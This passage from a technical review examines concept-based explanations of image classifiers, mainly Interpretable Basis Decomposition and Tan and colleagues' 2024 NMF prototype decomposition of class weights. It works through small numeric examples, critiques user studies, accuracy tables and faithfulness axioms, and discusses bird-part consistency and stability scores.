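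In the first study, both robots were the same network and only the explanation method differed. The study compared IBD with the class activation map, a gradient-based version of it called Grad-CAM, and Network Dissection, which treats each number in the feature vector as a component and names it after a matching concept. At least 40 workers gave 200 ratings for each network and pair of methods. On average, they rated IBD's explanations as more reasonable than those of every other method, for every network.

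These ratings don't test fidelity, because the workers could not know what the network had computed. One worker preferred IBD's account of a locker room because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room". The worker was comparing the explanation with what locker rooms usually contain, so a list of the objects in the picture, made without access to the classifier, might have been preferred for the same reason. A faithful explanation of a network that uses "airplane" to recognise crosswalks would probably be rated lower. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues warn in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that explanations of single predictions are open to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

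The display also left out most of the score. In the topiary garden example, the four largest concepts make up only 41% of it. A mask of the brightest pixels also looks the same whether its concept contributes 21% or 6%.

In the second study, the two robots were different networks that had made the same prediction, and both used the same explanation method. One was always ResNet50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or a mirror-image version of ResNet50. With IBD, workers tended to rate ResNet50 as more reasonable than the three weaker networks and about equal to its mirror image. IBD separated the networks better than class activation maps did, and about as well as Grad-CAM or slightly better.

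This design has a correct answer because ResNet50 is the more accurate network. But its features also gave the best concept detectors, with a precision of 0.804 against 0.625 for AlexNet. Better detectors label the right objects more often, and one worker preferred ResNet50 because, although both networks found the stove, ResNet50 came much closer on the doors and also found the work surface. The workers may therefore have been judging mainly the detectors rather than how the class weights combine them.

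Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to testing fidelity, because an explanation that sounded reasonable but misdescribed the model would fail it. The researchers who ran it trained classifiers on pictures with a written caption, so that some models relied on the caption and others on the object. They checked which one each model relied on by giving it the caption or the object alone. Fifty people then tried to tell from an explanation what a model relied on. With pixel heatmaps, 52% were right, which is close to guessing, while almost everyone was right with scores for concept activation vectors.

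### Missing concepts and nameless ones

One limit that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is that IBD can find only the concepts in its dictionary. They propose measuring this limit by the size of the residual, but the fit can attribute part of a missing concept to another concept. For example, suppose a class weight vector equals the vector of a missing concept, (1, 0), and the dictionary contains an overlapping concept, (0.6, 0.8). The fit leaves a residual of length 0.8 and gives the overlapping concept a coefficient of 0.6, even though the class doesn't use that concept.

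Separately trained detectors can be expected to overlap, because their training does not force their vectors to be perpendicular. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept* (2023) gives the example of "car" and "red" detectors whose vectors are not perpendicular, so the features of a car also count as red. The "airplane" in the crosswalk may have a similar origin, since a detector trained on photographs of airports could respond partly to tarmac.

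A larger dictionary would help only up to a point. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different labelled datasets lead to very different explanations, and that the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, which casts doubt on the explanations. In their studies with people, explanations became much less useful past a limit of 32 concepts or fewer.

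The second limit is that the residual may stay large even with a vast dictionary, because a network can use visual features that match no human concept. The residual can stay large only because IBD allows just a few concepts and requires positive coefficients. Without these constraints, any 2,048 linearly independent vectors would fit ResNet50's weights exactly.

Some later methods drew a larger vocabulary from phrases encoded by CLIP. Tan and colleagues absorbed the residual into the components, while others kept this unexplained part separate and studied it. For example, *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) divides a prediction into a weighted sum of labelled attributes and a remainder that depends on a small set of unlabelled features. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the same unlabelled features can serve several models trained on one feature space, so the remainder has some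 structure.

### The residual as one more component

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) uses no concept labels and allows a concept to be a subspace, such as a plane, whereas IBD uses a single direction. The method has four steps.

1. Collect local feature vectors from a set of images, for instance those of one class.
2. Write each vector as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible, and group the vectors that occur in each other's sums. This technique, sparse subspace clustering, finds groups that lie in a common low-dimensional subspace.
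3. Run principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, within each group. The leading directions span the concept.
4. Count everything perpendicular to all the concepts, the orthogonal complement, as one further component.

The class weight vector then splits exactly into one part per concept and a part w⊥ in the complement. Vielhaben and colleagues measure weight fidelity with a completeness score:

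η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

The vector w⊥ is the same as the least-squares residual. In the worked example, "wing" and "beak" would have a completeness η of 1 − 3/17, or 0.82. This score is computed from the weights alone, unlike the accuracy-based completeness score of Yeh and colleagues. The concept contributions always add up to the logit (without the bias), as Vielhaben and colleagues stress. This is true of any set of subspaces, even random ones, because the complement contributes the remainder, so only η indicates how much the concepts themselves cover.

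Their police van example shows how much weight fidelity and score can differ. At η = 0.5, the complement held half of the squared length of the weights but contributed negatively to the pictured van's logit, and the five concepts together contributed more than the whole logit.

They tested the method on ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet50 trained with an improved procedure. The table gives the average number of concepts needed to reach η = 0.5. The last column is the product of the two averages.

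| Way of finding concepts | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| k-means, a standard clustering method | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| Principal components of all features | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

A random subspace of 212 dimensions would hold only about a tenth of the squared length of w, so these subspaces capture something about the class. Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that 30 times as many concepts are needed when each is one-dimensional. But the principal components need fewer dimensions, and the list of multidimensional concepts is short because it counts 44 directions as one concept.

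The size of the residual also depends on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 with the original ResNet50 but only 0.49 with the improved version. The two networks have the same architecture, but the improved one was more accurate on the ten classes (84% against 80%). Across those classes, 30 concepts covered a smaller share of the improved network's weights than three concepts did for the original. A large residual in IBD may therefore reflect a richer feature space as well as a poor dictionary.

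A subspace is harder to interpret than a direction. Vielhaben and colleagues characterise each concept by the images that activate it most, measured by the length of the feature vector's part in the subspace. For the police van, they suggest the concepts could be windows with livery, livery, blue lights, building and tyres. But the class weights use only one direction within each subspace, so these images may not show what affects the class score. If a concept is the plane of the first two features and the class weights on them are (1, −1), features of (5, 5) activate the concept strongly but contribute nothing to the score, while (0, 5) lowers it. In the experiments, maps of where a concept is active and where it raises the score had an average correlation of 0.45.

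Vielhaben and colleagues inspected the images themselves to judge how distinct their concepts looked. Grobrügge and colleagues criticise the method because it doesn't measure whether people understand its concepts, and because the blocks in its heatmaps need not match meaningful parts. Their version clusters regions outlined by a segmentation model instead of grid cells.

### Testing the labelled concepts against unlabelled subspaces

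*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) used IBD as a baseline for disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), a method that leaves no residual. DRSA rotates the feature space and divides it into perpendicular blocks that together fill it. A block's relevance is the dot product of two projections onto it, one of the features and one of a vector c that describes how the network's output responds to the features. For a plain linear head, c is w. DRSA searches for a rotation in which every block has a high positive relevance on some pictures. For a basketball photograph and a different network, the four blocks picked out the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

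The comparison with IBD used the ResNet18 that Zhou and colleagues had released, seven scene classes and four components per method. Each component produced a heatmap over patches of 16×16 pixels. The test removed the most relevant patches of all four heatmaps from the image in parallel, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and recorded how quickly the class score fell. The score falls quickly, giving a low value in the table, if the components mark different things that all contribute to it.

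| Components | Area under the curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One heatmap, no division | 3.60 |
| Random blocks | 3.23 |
| IBD concepts | 2.57 |
| Blocks fitted to the features alone | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.16 |

IBD clearly outperformed random blocks, which is the best quantitative evidence here that its labelled directions matter to the network. Random blocks still achieved about a third of IBD's gain over the single heatmap, so some of that gain comes simply from dividing the score. The ranking of the top three is less certain because the error bars reach ±0.40, which is about the gap between IBD and DRSA and more than twice the gap between IBD and blocks fitted without regard to the classifier's response.

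The conditions also differed, because IBD's components were single directions, while each of the other methods' blocks had a quarter of all the dimensions. Chormai and colleagues had to adapt IBD to their framework because IBD's concept vectors overlap. The adapted version no longer guarantees that contributions stay positive when features and response agree, a property that their own blocks have.

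Perpendicular components did well here but badly in the experiments of Vielhaben and colleagues, where only one of them mattered much to the prediction. This is probably because the two groups found the components differently. Vielhaben and colleagues made existing subspaces perpendicular one after another, so the first could take most of what the subspaces shared. DRSA adjusts all blocks together and favours solutions that spread the relevance among them.

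The patch test measures whether a decomposition separates regions that matter to the classifier, but not whether a label such as "sofa" correctly describes what the classifier responds to there. IBD would get the same result with the labels "wall" and "sofa" swapped, and DRSA's blocks have no labels.

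## Object parts found without labels, 2024

Interpretable Basis Decomposition needs a dictionary labelled in advance, and it leaves a large residual. In 2024, Tan and colleagues proposed a method to avoid both problems. It finds object parts, such as heads and wings, in the classifier's own features without labels, then divides the residual among these parts so that they add up exactly to the class weight vector. The parts come from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which other researchers had already applied to network features.

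### Why non-negative factors tend to be parts

Let F be a table with one row for every grid position in a set of pictures and one column for each of the D features. NMF looks for two smaller tables, E and P, that have no negative entries and make

‖F − EP‖²

as small as possible. P has k rows, p₁ to p_k, which are vectors in feature space. E holds the amount of each p at every grid position. The product approximates each local vector h by a sum e₁p₁ + … + e_kp_k, to which p₁ to p_k can only add, never subtract.

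A small example shows why this favours parts. Suppose half of the positions show a wing, with features (1, 1, 0), and half show a beak, with features (0, 1, 1). Principal component analysis, without subtracting the average, gives the directions (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Half their sum is the wing and half their difference is the beak, so the fit is exact, but the first direction mixes wing and beak and the second contrasts them. NMF cannot use the second direction because it has a negative entry. It cannot use the first either, because it has no way to subtract the beak and leave a wing. The only two rows with which NMF fits the data exactly are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), up to their lengths.

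NMF does not always find parts. With pixels as columns, it finds mouths, noses and eyes in well-aligned photographs of faces. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) confirmed that it finds whole faces in a less well-aligned collection. Hoyer obtained parts from that collection only by forcing each component to concentrate on a few pixels. Network features are probably easier to factorise, because a beak has similar features wherever it appears.

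The factors may also not be unique. If wings have the features (2, 2, 1) and beaks (1, 2, 2), the rows (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3) also fit the data exactly. Donoho and Stodden showed in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that this can happen whenever every entry of the data is positive. They also proved that NMF recovers the true parts if each part has a pixel that no other part uses and the data contain every combination of parts. They tested this on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso, which is in every drawing, contaminated several of them. A background shared by all pictures of a class, such as water behind a sea bird, could appear in several prototypes in the same way.

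To compute the factors, Tan and colleagues use update rules from Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. Starting from positive numbers, the rules alternate between

E ← E · (FPᵀ) / (EPPᵀ) and P ← P · (EᵀF) / (EᵀEP)

where the dot and the slash multiply and divide entry by entry. Every factor is non-negative, so no entry can become negative, and Lee and Seung proved that the error never increases. But the rules may settle on a solution that is not the best one, and different starting numbers can lead to different parts.

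### Three earlier uses on network features

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018), Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk applied NMF to the features of a trained network. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They arranged each column of E on the picture grid to get a heatmap for each component. In pictures of a gymnast, a single component covered most of the body. Two components separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated arms from legs, and a fourth marked the beam. The components matched hand-labelled parts best when k was between 3 and 5.

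The components often matched the labelled parts only loosely. For cows, the overlap with the labelled area (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 59% for the neck and torso, 41% for the head and 22% for the legs. A method trained on labelled parts reached 61%, 42% and 31%. In photographs of motorbikes, two of three components marked the top and the bottom of the wheels, and a fourth marked people, who were in 60% of the pictures. The procedure does not use the class weights, so a component shows what is common in the features, whether or not the head uses it.

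Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, connected the components to the head. Their method, ICE, factorises the features of one class's images and splits the logit as

w·z = ē₁(p₁·w) + … + ē_k(p_k·w) + u·w

where ē is the average amount of a component in the picture and u is the average of what NMF failed to reproduce. This decomposes the features, not the weights: w stays whole, and p·w is the importance of a component for the class. The unexplained part remains visible as a separate term.

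Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with principal components and k-means clustering. Principal components reproduced the classifier's outputs slightly better than NMF, and clustering did worst. They then tested whether 157 people could recognise the components. Each participant saw a picture with one component highlighted and had to pick the matching component from five, each illustrated by example pictures. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

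| Network and pictures | NMF | Clustering | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The components that fit best were the hardest to recognise. NMF's lead over principal components was statistically significant in all three rows, but its lead over clustering was significant only for Inception-V3.

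*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises the features of image crops instead of grid positions. It uses all images the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. If a component is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their features at an earlier layer. In one example, a network classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential components were dirt, which is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and ski pants, which people typically wear when they shovel snow.

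CRAFT ranks the components by multiplying their amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measuring how much of the variation in the output each component causes. For one picture and a linear head, a component's score is its squared contribution to the logit divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. A component that lowers the logit therefore ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

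Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's output on new pictures. They divided the accuracy of people who had learned with explanations by that of people who had learned without them, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. On huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best heatmap method scored 1.34. On fossil leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the best heatmap method scored 1.13. On two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, and no method clearly helped.

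### The 2024 algorithm

ICE and CRAFT explain a head without rewriting it, whereas Tan and colleagues use the components to rewrite each class weight vector w in five steps.

1. Collect the local feature vectors of images from one class in a table F and factorise it with NMF. The k rows of P are the initial prototypes. The updates stop after 200 rounds, or earlier if the error hardly changes.
2. Find the coefficients s₁ to s_k that bring s₁p₁ + … + s_kp_k as close as possible to w. This is the least-squares fit described earlier, and the coefficients may be negative.
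3. Compute the residual r, which is w minus the fit.
4. Divide the residual into k shares, r₁ to r_k, that add up to r. The heatmap of each share should look as similar as possible to the heatmap of the prototype that receives it.
5. Add each share to its scaled prototype. The final prototypes are qᵢ = sᵢpᵢ + rᵢ.

Step 4 minimises

‖Norm(Fp₁) − Norm(Fr₁)‖² + … + ‖Norm(Fp_k) − Norm(Fr_k)‖²

where Fp is the list of the prototype's scores at all grid positions and Norm removes differences in overall brightness. Tan and colleagues chose this normalisation because people judge a heatmap by which areas are brighter than others. They also describe a simpler split, which gives each prototype a fixed fraction of r in proportion to its coefficient, and warn that it could move the prototypes to less meaningful places in the feature space.

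On pictures of birds, three prototypes per class marked the head, the belly and the wing. Five prototypes added the legs and breast, and ten added smaller parts such as the throat and tail. Changing k, the number of prototypes per class, does not require retraining the network.

NMF needs non-negative data, which ResNets provide. The experiments also used ViT-Base, a vision transformer, and CoC-Tiny, a small network that treats a picture as a set of points. Their features can be negative, so Tan and colleagues set all negative features to zero before the factorisation. The resulting prototypes still looked like parts, although the transformer's were less clearly separated.

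### Accuracy before and after the residual returns

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes both with only the scaled prototypes from step 2 and with the final prototypes.

| Head | ResNet34 | ViT-Base | CoC-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scaled prototypes per class | 16.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| 5 scaled prototypes per class | 20.4% | 52.1% | 49.3% |
| 10 scaled prototypes per class | 28.4% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
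| 3, 5 or 10 final prototypes per class | 75.1% | 76.3% | 71.9% |
| Original head | 75.1% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

With three prototypes, the ResNet keeps less than a quarter of its accuracy, while the other two networks keep about two thirds. Adding the residual back restores full accuracy in all three networks at every k. Tan and colleagues see this as evidence that the last steps make it possible to tell classes apart using the prototypes.

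But the recovery is a matter of arithmetic:

q₁ + … + q_k = (s₁p₁ + … + s_kp_k) + (r₁ + … + r_k) = (w − r) + r = w

The sum is w whatever the prototypes are and however step 4 divides the residual. In the worked example, the scaled prototypes are (2, 2, 0) for "wing" and (0, 1, 1) for "beak", and the residual is (1, −1, 1). Giving each prototype half of the residual restores the weights:

(2.5, 1.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 0.5, 1.5) = (3, 2, 2)

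So does a split that ignores wings and beaks altogether:

(10, 0, 0) + (−7, 2, 2) = (3, 2, 2)

Both give the same logit as the original head for every image. With k = 1, the method would return w as the only "prototype", again with no loss of accuracy. The program optimises only k − 1 shares and sets the last one to the remainder of r, so the shares add up to r even before optimisation starts. The 75.1% accuracy is therefore that of the unmodified ResNet34, and it would be the same if random vectors replaced the parts.

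Tan and colleagues also support their heatmaps by listing four properties of a faithful explanation, including that the contributions add up to the prediction and that features the prediction does not depend on get no credit. Their heatmaps have all four properties, but so do those of (10, 0, 0) and (−7, 2, 2), because the head is linear.

The table measures how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on the residual. For ResNet34 with three prototypes, removing the residual lowers accuracy by 58.7 percentage points. The recognisable parts that NMF found are thus a small portion of what that network needs to tell 1,000 classes apart.

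### Why the parts alone recover so little

The figures are probably low because each set of prototypes comes from the images of a single class. These prototypes describe what the class looks like, while the class weight vector has to separate the class from 999 others. Tan and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it follows partly from how the fit works.

The least-squares residual r is perpendicular to every prototype. If a picture's features z are a mixture of the prototypes, r·z is zero and the rebuilt logit is exact. This roughly holds for pictures of the class itself, to the extent that NMF reproduces their features. Pictures of other classes contain things the prototypes lack, so their rebuilt logits can be far off.

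For example, if the features are fur, a harness and yellow eyes, all sled dogs might have the values (4, 1, 0) and all wolves (5, 0, 1). A classifier can tell them apart with the weights (0, 1, −1) for "sled dog" and (0, −1, 1) for "wolf", which ignore fur. With one prototype per class, NMF gives (4, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). The least-squares fit to each class's weights using its prototype is (4, 1, 0)/17 for "sled dog" and (5, 0, 1)/26 for "wolf".

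| Picture | "Sled dog", original | "Wolf", original | "Sled dog", rebuilt | "Wolf", rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled dog | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Wolf | −1 | 1 | 1.18 | 1 |

Each class keeps its correct logit on its own pictures. But the rival's logit rises from −1 to about 1 because both rebuilt heads now give fur a positive weight, and the rebuilt classifier misclassifies the wolf as a sled dog. The original "sled dog" head has a negative weight on yellow eyes. Since no sled dog has yellow eyes, the prototype has a zero there, and no multiple of it can reproduce that weight, which ends up in the residual.

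If this explanation is right, the rebuilt ResNet34 should fail mainly because the logits of wrong classes are too high, and prototypes built from a class and its closest competing classes should do better. Both predictions would be easy to check. The explanation does not cover why the other two networks keep so much more of their accuracy. Perhaps each class weight vector in those networks points closer to the direction of that class's features.

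The least-squares criterion may also contribute, because it minimises the length of r rather than the errors in the logits. Coefficients fitted to the predictions might recover more accuracy from the same prototypes.

ICE lost less accuracy than these low figures suggest, but it used more components and chose among fewer classes. When Zhang and colleagues classified pictures using its reconstructed features, accuracy dropped by only 2–5%. The two methods are closely related, since projecting the features gives the same logits as projecting the weights, although ICE also requires non-negative amounts. But ICE needed 30 or more components per class for this result, and each picture had only five candidate classes. Tan and colleagues used at most ten prototypes, and their rebuilt head had to choose among all 1,000 classes.

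### How the residual gets divided

Every way of dividing the residual restores the accuracy, so the method relies only on the heatmap condition in step 4 to preserve the prototypes' meaning. This condition has several weaknesses.

The condition compares each share with the initial prototype but does not involve the final prototype, whose heatmap the user sees. How much a badly matched share changes that heatmap depends on the share's size, which the normalisation removes. If a coefficient s is negative, the condition can even have the opposite of its intended effect, because a share that matches the initial prototype then opposes the scaled one.

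A perfect match for every prototype is usually impossible. Each share would have to be a multiple of its own prototype, apart from a uniform change in brightness, but the residual is the part of w that no combination of the prototypes can express. Some mismatch is therefore unavoidable, and a condition that ignores size can favour putting all of it in one share.

The worked example uses three grid positions, each with a single active feature, so the heatmap of a vector is its three numbers. Norm rescales every heatmap to run from 0 to 1. The heatmaps of "wing" and "beak" are then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

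| Division of the residual | Share for "wing" | Share for "beak" | Mismatch, "wing" | Mismatch, "beak" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Almost all to "beak" | (0.01, 0.01, 0) | (0.99, −1.01, 1) | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The second division halves the total mismatch. It gives "wing" a tiny share that matches its heatmap perfectly and leaves nearly all of the residual to "beak". The initial "beak" prototype weighted the second and third features equally strongly and gave the first no weight. The final prototype is (0.99, −0.01, 2), so it now responds to the first feature and hardly at all to the second.

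Tan and colleagues optimised with Nelder–Mead, a search method that works without derivatives, and limited it to 100 iterations. For N unknowns, Nelder–Mead keeps N + 1 trial solutions and typically replaces the worst one at each iteration. With ResNet34 and three prototypes, there are 1,024 unknowns (two free shares of 512 numbers each), so 100 iterations would typically replace less than a tenth of the trial solutions. SciPy, the software library they used, allows 200 iterations per unknown by default, or 204,800 in this case.

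By default, SciPy also creates the trial solutions by changing one number of the starting point at a time, usually by 5%. After 100 iterations, the shares would still be very close to where they started, and the paper does not give the starting point. But Tan and colleagues report that the optimised split scores much better than the proportional one on consistency and stability, which measure whether a prototype marks the same part across images and under noise. If the search barely changed the shares, the starting point must have been something other than the proportional split, and it would account for most of the improvement.

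If each share were just a multiple of the residual r, the condition could not determine the multiples. The shares' heatmaps would differ from r's only in brightness, which the normalisation removes, so all divisions with positive multiples would get the same score. With three prototypes, only two numbers would be unknown, so a hundred iterations would otherwise be reasonable.

The paper's description fits the version with full vectors, but the iteration limit fits the version with multiples. The code would show which version was used, but neither the paper nor the research group's summary of it, SmartLab's *One paper was accepted in ICML 2024* (2024), links to code. The paper mentions only that the NMF step reuses the code that Collins and colleagues released.

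### Comparison with networks trained on prototypes

Tan and colleagues present full accuracy as their method's main advantage over earlier part-prototype networks. Those networks have prototypes built in and need retraining. They compare a picture with each prototype, usually keep only the best match in the picture, and compute the class scores from these similarities. ProtoPNet (2019) was the first prominent example.

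None of these methods had results on ImageNet, so Tan and colleagues ran the released code for four of them, using a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet as the backbone.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 63.4% |
| TesNet | ran out of memory |
| ProtoPool | ran out of memory |
| Tan and colleagues | 75.1% |

The first two methods lose 9.6 and 11.7 percentage points compared with the original network. Part of that loss may come from running code on a dataset its developers had not tuned it for. The memory failures, which occurred on a 24-gigabyte graphics card even with one picture at a time, do show a practical advantage of working with a trained head.

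However, the accuracy figures measure different things. ProtoPNet has to classify pictures through its prototypes, so its 65.5% indicates how well those prototypes work. The 75.1% is the accuracy of an ordinary classifier whose weights have been written as a sum. Tan and colleagues' scaled prototypes keep the heatmaps of the parts that NMF found, reversed where a coefficient is negative, and reach at most 28.4%. Comparing that figure with ProtoPNet's isn't fair either, because the scaled prototypes weren't trained to classify.

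On birds, the method's accuracy is 82.3% with ResNet34 and 86.2% with ResNet152, while the best retrained prototype networks reach 82.8% and 83.8%. These results show that ordinary classifiers with simple training are about as accurate as specialised prototype networks, or more so, but accuracy on the smaller datasets doesn't measure the quality of the parts either.

Tan and colleagues also describe a person using the prototypes to correct a mistake. The network misclassified a picture of an oboe. One prototype of the predicted class responded to long thin pipes and another to triggers, so the class was probably a gun. Setting the pipe prototype's contribution to zero changed the prediction to "oboe".

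The correction is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the prototype stands for a pipe. Removing any large enough positive contribution from the winning class lets the runner-up win, and an arbitrary split of the weights also has such contributions. A stronger test would be to define the prototype's meaning in advance, remove the prototype for many pictures, and check whether predictions change mainly in pictures that show a pipe.

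## Whether the adjusted parts keep their meaning, 2024 to 2026

The decomposed head of Tan and colleagues reproduces the original classifier whatever its prototypes are, so its accuracy can't show whether a "wing" prototype still responds to wings after absorbing part of the residual. That evidence has to come from the heatmaps. Tan and colleagues tested them with two scores that Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, designed for networks with built-in prototypes.

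### Two scores from annotated birds

Both scores use the CUB bird photographs, in which people have marked the positions of 15 body parts. For each prototype and photograph, Huang and colleagues enlarge the heatmap to the size of the photograph and draw a 72×72-pixel box around the heatmap's brightest point. They then record which marked parts lie inside the box.

The consistency score is the share of prototypes that mark the same body part across pictures. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part lies inside its box in at least 80% of the test pictures of its class. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo marked the head in 97% of them, while another marked the wing in some pictures and the belly or feet in others.

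For the stability score, Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each picture and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. The score is the share of pictures in which it does, averaged over all prototypes.

In a picture of a common width, 224 pixels, the box covers a tenth of the area. Seven of the 15 parts (beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes) are on or next to the head, so a prototype that roughly follows the head will probably pass the consistency test. A prototype that marks whichever wing is visible may fail, because the annotations treat the left and right wings as different parts. The stability score counts a prototype as stable even if it marks empty sky both before and after the noise is added, because the box contains no parts either time. Both scores weight all prototypes equally, even those that contribute almost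 nothing to the logit.

### Results on five networks

Tan and colleagues used three prototypes per class. The table compares their scores with the best result among the six earlier methods they included. It also lists the full version of Huang and colleagues' network, which Tan and colleagues left out. They compared against the basic version instead and described this as fairer.

| Network | Consistency, decomposed head | Best of six earlier methods | Full 2022 network | Stability, decomposed head | Best of six earlier methods | Full 2022 network |
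|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 62.3 | 53.3 | 70.6 | 79.5 | 66.3 | 72.1 |
| ResNet152 | 60.0 | 50.7 | 62.1 | 76.0 | 65.7 | 70.8 |
| VGG19 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 63.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 67.6 |
| DenseNet161 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 72.0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 71.8 |

The decomposed head beats all six earlier methods in eight of the ten comparisons. It loses to TesNet on consistency with DenseNet161 and to ProtoPool on stability with VGG19. It scores lower than the full 2022 network on consistency with all five backbones, but higher on stability with four. Tan and colleagues quote some leads that are larger than those in the table because they compare against a weaker method. For DenseNet121's stability, they give a lead of 23.7 points, but the lead over the best earlier method is 16.7.

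These results are good for a method that leaves the trained classifier unchanged, but between 35% and 50% of its prototypes fail the consistency test. Tan and colleagues trained their own classifiers with a simpler procedure, so some of the difference in results may come from the features rather than from how the head was divided.

Scoring the undivided class weight vector w would be a useful control. If its heatmap usually peaks on the bird's head, three copies of w/3 would all count as consistent, although they are the same prototype. Neither score penalises such duplicates. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) measures duplication separately, for instance by the distance between the brightest positions of different prototypes in one picture. By these measures, ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped heavily, while those of PIPNet, a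 later network, were almost perfectly separated.

### Constrained against proportional division

Tan and colleagues also compared three versions of the prototypes on birds, using ResNet34: the initial ones from NMF, the final ones from their optimised division of the residual, and final ones from a simple proportional division. They tested 3, 5 and 10 prototypes per class and plotted the scores without printing the numbers. The optimised division scored much higher than the proportional one in every case. With 5 and 10 prototypes, it also scored clearly higher than the initial prototypes, which they call surprising. They do not claim such an improvement for 3 prototypes, the number used for their main results.

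The proportional division is a weak baseline because the coefficients may have opposite signs. Coefficients of 1 and −0.9 sum to 0.1, so the prototypes' shares of the residual r are 10r and −9r, and even a small residual can outweigh both prototypes. Equal shares of r/k would avoid this problem and make a fairer comparison.

The adjusted prototypes may improve on the initial ones because they contrast parts more sharply. The residual r is perpendicular to every initial prototype, so on pictures of the class itself, its heatmap is close to zero wherever NMF reproduces the features well. The heatmaps of the shares add up to the residual's heatmap, so they must nearly cancel there. If one share brightens the head by 5, the others together must darken it by about 5. A "head" prototype could become brighter on heads and darker on wings, while a "wing" prototype did the reverse. Both peaks would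 become more reliable, but the head prototype would then represent "head rather than wing".

A higher score also doesn't show that a prototype has kept its meaning. Huang and colleagues' procedure scores each version separately, so a prototype that moved from the belly to the head would score higher if it marked the head more reliably. One could test this by recording the part each prototype marks most often before and after the division, and counting how many stay the same.

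### What the four axioms guarantee

Tan and colleagues also argue that their heatmaps are faithful because they satisfy four axioms about how an explanation should divide a prediction among the features:

- **Sensitivity:** a feature gets no credit if the prediction does not depend on it, and some credit if it does.
- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the prediction.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
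- **Symmetry:** two features with exactly the same role get the same credit.

Completeness holds because the final prototypes add up to w. One could choose all but one of them at random and set the last to w minus their sum, and completeness would still hold exactly. Completeness is therefore no evidence that a prototype represents a wing.

The other axioms hold for a similar reason. Once the prototypes' credits are added together, the credit of each feature at each position depends only on the feature's value there and its weight in w, not on how w was divided.

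The axioms can fail for a single prototype, which is what the user looks at. Suppose w = (0, 2) is divided into (5, 1) and (−5, 1). The logit does not depend on the first feature, yet one prototype's heatmap is bright wherever that feature occurs and the other's is dark. Some meaningful prototypes have to violate symmetry. In the running example, w = (3, 2, 2) weights the second and third features equally, but dividing the residual equally produces a "wing" prototype of (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), which weights them differently, as a wing prototype should.

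The axioms do describe an advantage of a decomposed head over most networks with built-in prototypes. Those networks usually keep only the best match for each prototype in a picture, so other bright areas in the heatmap may not affect the score. A decomposed head counts every position, so its heatmaps show all the places on the grid where the evidence lies, whatever the individual vectors mean.

### Other classes and the size of the residual

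Both bird scores use only pictures of the prototype's own class, where the residual is hardest to detect. In the earlier example of sled dogs and wolves, adding the residual to the "sled dog" prototype lowers its score on wolves from 1.18 to −1 but leaves its score on sled dogs unchanged, so a test on sled dogs alone would miss the change.

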